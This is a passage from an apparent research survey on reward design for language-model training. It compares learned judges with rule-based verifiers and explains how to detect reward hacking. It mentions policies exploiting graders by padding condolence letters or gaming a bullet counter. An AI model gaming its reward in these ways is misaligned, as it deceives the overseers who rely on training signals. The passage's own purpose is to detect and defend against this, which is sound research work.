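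Jia and colleagues found evidence in favor of learned graders. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to critique two pieces of writing before scoring them. The policy trained with this judge kept improving and resisted reward hacking better than one trained with a preference reward model. The two runs also used different versions of the training algorithm, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning alone does not make a judge robust, as the failure of Huang and colleagues' fallback judge showed. Jia and colleagues use their judge only for writing because they consider rules more reliable for tasks with definite answers.

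Routing protects only part of the training set from these failures. In Yin and colleagues' routed mixture, the reward model still scored every chat prompt, so a policy could learn to pad its letters of condolence just as it could with a single grader. Some verifiers can also be exploited, such as the bullet counter for prompt B.

Even when one learned grader scores every response, the builder can monitor training by running a verifier on responses to checkable prompts, without using its verdicts as rewards. If the grader's scores rise while the verifier's pass rate falls, as happened when Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify mathematics with a reward model alone, the policy is exploiting the grader. Open-ended prompts have no verifier, so a person or a stronger judge still needs to read a sample of the responses to them.
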